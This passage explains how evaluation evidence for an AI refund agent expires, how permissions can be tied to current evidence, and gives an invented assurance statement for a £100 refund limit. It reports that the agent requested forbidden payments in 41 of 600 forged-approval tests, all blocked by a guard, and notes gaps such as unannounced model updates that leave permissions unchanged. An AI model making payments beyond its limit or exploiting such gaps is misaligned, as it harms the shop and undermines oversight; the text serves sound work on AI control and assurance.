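Combined evidence still applies only to the configuration that the assessor examined. Hsu and colleagues give each profile an end date and a list of changes that void it. In their two worked examples, a profile lasts one month or until any material change, whichever comes first. An AgentStripes result covers one released version and lapses with the next release. After twelve months, an assessor must repeat the assessment before anyone reuses the result. The one-month and twelve-month limits both appear to be judgements about what is practical.

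The last column of the table is a suggestion for the refund agent, assuming that a guard enforces the limit.

| What changes | Hsu and colleagues | Naik and colleagues | What the shop could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Void if the change can alter tested behaviour | Ratings from runs lapse if they depend on the changed model service | Keep the review of the guard's code and repeat the agent's tests |
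| Prompt | Void if the change can alter tested behaviour | The result lapses if the prompt is part of a new release | Same as for a new model |
| Tools | Void if a tool adds a more consequential kind of action | The result lapses if the tool is part of a new release | Check whether the tool can move money, then repeat the agent's tests |
| Permissions | Void if the agent gains such an action or loses a critical control | The result lapses if they are part of a new release | Re-examine every route around the guard |
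| Environment | Void if the agent enters a new operating domain | No separate rule for the setting | Test the new setting; the old result still covers the old one |

When only the model service changes, Naik and colleagues let ratings based on code or documentation stand, because the files haven't changed. The shop can decide what to retest in the same way, by asking which evidence depended on the part that changed. A new model doesn't affect a review of the guard's code, but if the limit is only a sentence in the prompt, a new model removes nearly all the support for it. Hsu and colleagues leave open which changes require a full new evaluation and which need only limited retesting.

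A list of changes doesn't help when nobody notices a change. The company that supplies the model may update it without telling the shop, and the profile would then look valid when it no longer is. An end date limits how long this can last. Hsu and colleagues also mention a stricter option where a profile expires every few days or weeks unless someone renews it with fresh information.

### Permissions that follow the evidence

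A lapsed claim doesn't by itself stop the agent, which may go on paying refunds for months after its last valid test. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, November 2026) proposes tying the agent's permissions to the current evidence. The owner first sets a limit on what the agent may ever do. Software then determines which claims the current evidence supports and applies the owner's policy to decide how much of that permission the agent may use.

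Evidence counts only if it is both valid and applicable. In one of Shajari's examples, an evaluation of version 17 of an agent's harness is still valid after the agent moves to version 18, because it is genuine and unexpired, but it may no longer apply. If the refund shop replaces its model, its policy might let the agent recommend refunds but require an employee to pay them until the new model has passed the tests. The agent could then pay small refunds by itself again.

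An agent can lose permissions even if it stays the same. Shajari describes a trading agent tested under particular assumptions about market volatility. If the market becomes far more volatile, those tests no longer apply, and the agent may lose the right to trade without human approval.

An approval can also lapse before the action takes place. Suppose the refund agent gets permission for an £80 refund at 9:00, and at 9:05, while the payment is still in a queue, the shop learns that the supplier has changed the model. Shajari's system numbers each set of permissions and attaches the current number to every approved action. When the payment reaches the front of the queue, its number is out of date, so the system rejects it and the agent has to ask again.

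Shajari built a prototype for trading with a simulated broker. In controlled scenarios, permissions shrank and recovered with the evidence, and a local gateway rejected outdated orders. This shows that the mechanism can work in one program, but not that it would prevent harm in a real business, which Shajari doesn't claim. The system also responds only to changes it detects, so an unannounced model update would leave the agent's permissions as they were. But if a shop cut permissions after every small edit, its employees would often have to go back to paying refunds by hand.

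### A model statement of the refund claim

*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for planning agent deployments, calls for an assurance requirement to specify the claim, the test method, the criterion for passing, the population, the workload, the version and the treatment of uncertainty. It also distinguishes a capability that is absent from one that nobody has evaluated. Huang similarly distinguishes a check that nobody ran from one that found nothing. In the next version of AgentStripes, Naik and colleagues plan to record whether evidence is missing because the judges never saw the relevant file or because the release has no such file.

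A statement for the refund agent could follow these rules. All its figures are invented.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | Completed refunds on one order, including store credit, never total more than £100 without a named employee's approval of the order and amount |
| Version | Agent 3.2 with model version 5, prompt 14, guard 2.1 and one refund tool; store-credit tool removed |
| Operating domain | English-language chats with customers of the UK shop about orders in pounds |
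| Method | Static: review of the guard's code and the agent's permissions. Simulated: 600 different forged approvals, one run each. Field: comparison of the live payment ledger with the approval log |
| Runs | 600 simulated runs, of which the tester could check 597; 6,200 live chats in October 2026 |
| Failed | No simulated runs and no live chats. The agent requested a forbidden payment in 41 simulated runs, and the guard blocked all 41 |
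| Could not be checked | Three simulated runs, because the dummy ledger stopped recording; how the live payment system handles two requests at the same instant |
| Bound, with 95% confidence | For forged approvals like those tested, fewer than 0.5% of runs break the limit. If all three unchecked runs were failures, the figure is 1.3% |
| Tester | An outside laboratory, which chose the scenarios and read the ledgers; the shop paid for the work |
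| Date | 2 November 2026 |
| Expiry | 2 December 2026, or any earlier change to the model, prompt, tools, permissions, guard or operating domain |

The three unchecked runs have their own row because counting them as passes would hide the missing checks, and counting them as failures would record failures that nobody saw. The two bounds let the reader judge how much the missing checks matter.

The statement also doesn't add the 6,200 live chats to the 597 simulated runs. Combining them would give a bound of about 0.04%, but most of the live customers never tried to forge an approval.
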